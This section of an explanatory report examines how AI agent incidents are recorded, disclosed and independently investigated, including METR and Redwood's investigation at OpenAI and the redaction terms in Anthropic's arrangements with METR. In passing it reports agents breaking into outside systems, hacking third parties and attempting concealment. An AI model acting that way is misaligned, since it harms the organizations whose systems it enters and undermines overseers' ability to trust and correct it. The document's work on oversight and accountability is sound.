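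These databases are useful for finding out whether something similar has happened before, but much less useful for finding out why. An entry based on news coverage usually lacks the system prompt, the exact model version, the tools the agent could use and any replay results. Sidhu and colleagues also found that the AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, none of which has been applied to all its entries. A search by type of cause will therefore miss cases.

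Incident counts can also mislead, because they omit incidents that reporters never hear about and nobody knows how many agent runs ended without trouble. An agent with 40 incidents in a database may still be safer than one with ten if people use it ten times as often.

A deployer can improve the record by submitting its own entry with the versions, the agent's permissions, the replay counts and the fix. It should check before publishing that the details don't identify customers, and update the entry when the diagnosis changes. For example, an entry written in July that described Anthropic's incidents as mainly operational failures would have needed revision in September.

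### How one disclosure led to another

Disclosure can lead other organizations to look for incidents of their own, even where no reporting law connects them. Anthropic says OpenAI's announcement prompted the search that uncovered Anthropic's own incidents, some of which had gone unnoticed for months. Anthropic then encouraged other laboratories to search. By the end of August, METR had done a first scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

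An organization may not have noticed that an agent broke into its systems, so the company responsible should notify it before finishing the analysis. The organization needs to know what the agent accessed and when, and it can change its passwords without knowing why the agent broke in.

### Independent investigation when the vendor is the subject

A vendor that investigates its own model decides what counts as evidence against it. An outside investigator can correct for this, but the vendor usually controls the evidence and so strongly influences the terms of the investigation.

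METR and Redwood Research's investigation at OpenAI shows how much an investigation's terms affect what it can conclude. OpenAI set the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13, and the parties agreed on seven questions, on topics including the agents' instructions, reasoning, collaboration and attempts at concealment. OpenAI requested one of these questions, which asked whether the ExploitGym exercise had contributed to the behavior. The agreement excluded how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how OpenAI had handled the incident. The investigators could therefore describe the agents in detail but could not judge OpenAI's own decisions.

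The investigators could request data from OpenAI but could not retrieve it directly from its systems. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the main model, which was behind most of the activity, so they could not use replays, the best test of an explanation, for that model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and closed it to its own researchers too.

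OpenAI could also redact any non-public information apart from the broad scope and terms. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so Wijk and colleagues paraphrased some of the others. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. This statement is valuable because readers can't tell from a redacted report how much is missing.

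METR took no payment apart from the free credits, but it depends on companies inviting it back. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that knowing they might discourage other developers from allowing such investigations affected their judgment while they drafted the report and negotiated redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. This disclosure helps readers judge the report, but the pressure will remain as long as access is voluntary.

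Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on September 9, is broader. It runs for eight weeks, and both sides can extend it. METR gets transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. In July, Anthropic said the planned review would include access to the models, which would let METR run its own replays. But METR does not appear to have published its findings on these incidents by early December, so Anthropic's account still lacks the planned independent check.

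The UK AI Security Institute was in a stronger position with its own incident because it had run the tests and already had the transcripts. It published its first report on August 4. Anthropic's analysis and a second report from the institute came out together 80 days later, so readers could compare the two that same day. A deployer with complete logs has a similar but smaller advantage in a dispute with its vendor.

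### Who controls the redactions

Anthropic has since given outsiders more access to its general safety work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to that of employees. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the team has six researchers, with company laptops and office space. Under the new terms, Anthropic can't veto publication and can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

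However, formal rights don't show how much the public will learn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under earlier terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. By contrast, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential details that might help rivals move faster.

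The two cases aren't a fair test of Anthropic's openness. The first review relied only on a risk report, while the second examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, which competitors would like to know. But METR says Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in the second case, which is much broader than the categories announced in October. Either the assessment had different terms or the categories are broader in practice than they sound.

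METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that the redactions were extensive, and list much of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A deployer relying on an outside investigation of its vendor should look for a similar list and a plain account of who chose the questions and the data. If the vendor excluded its own decisions from the investigation's scope, the deployer should ask the vendor about them directly.
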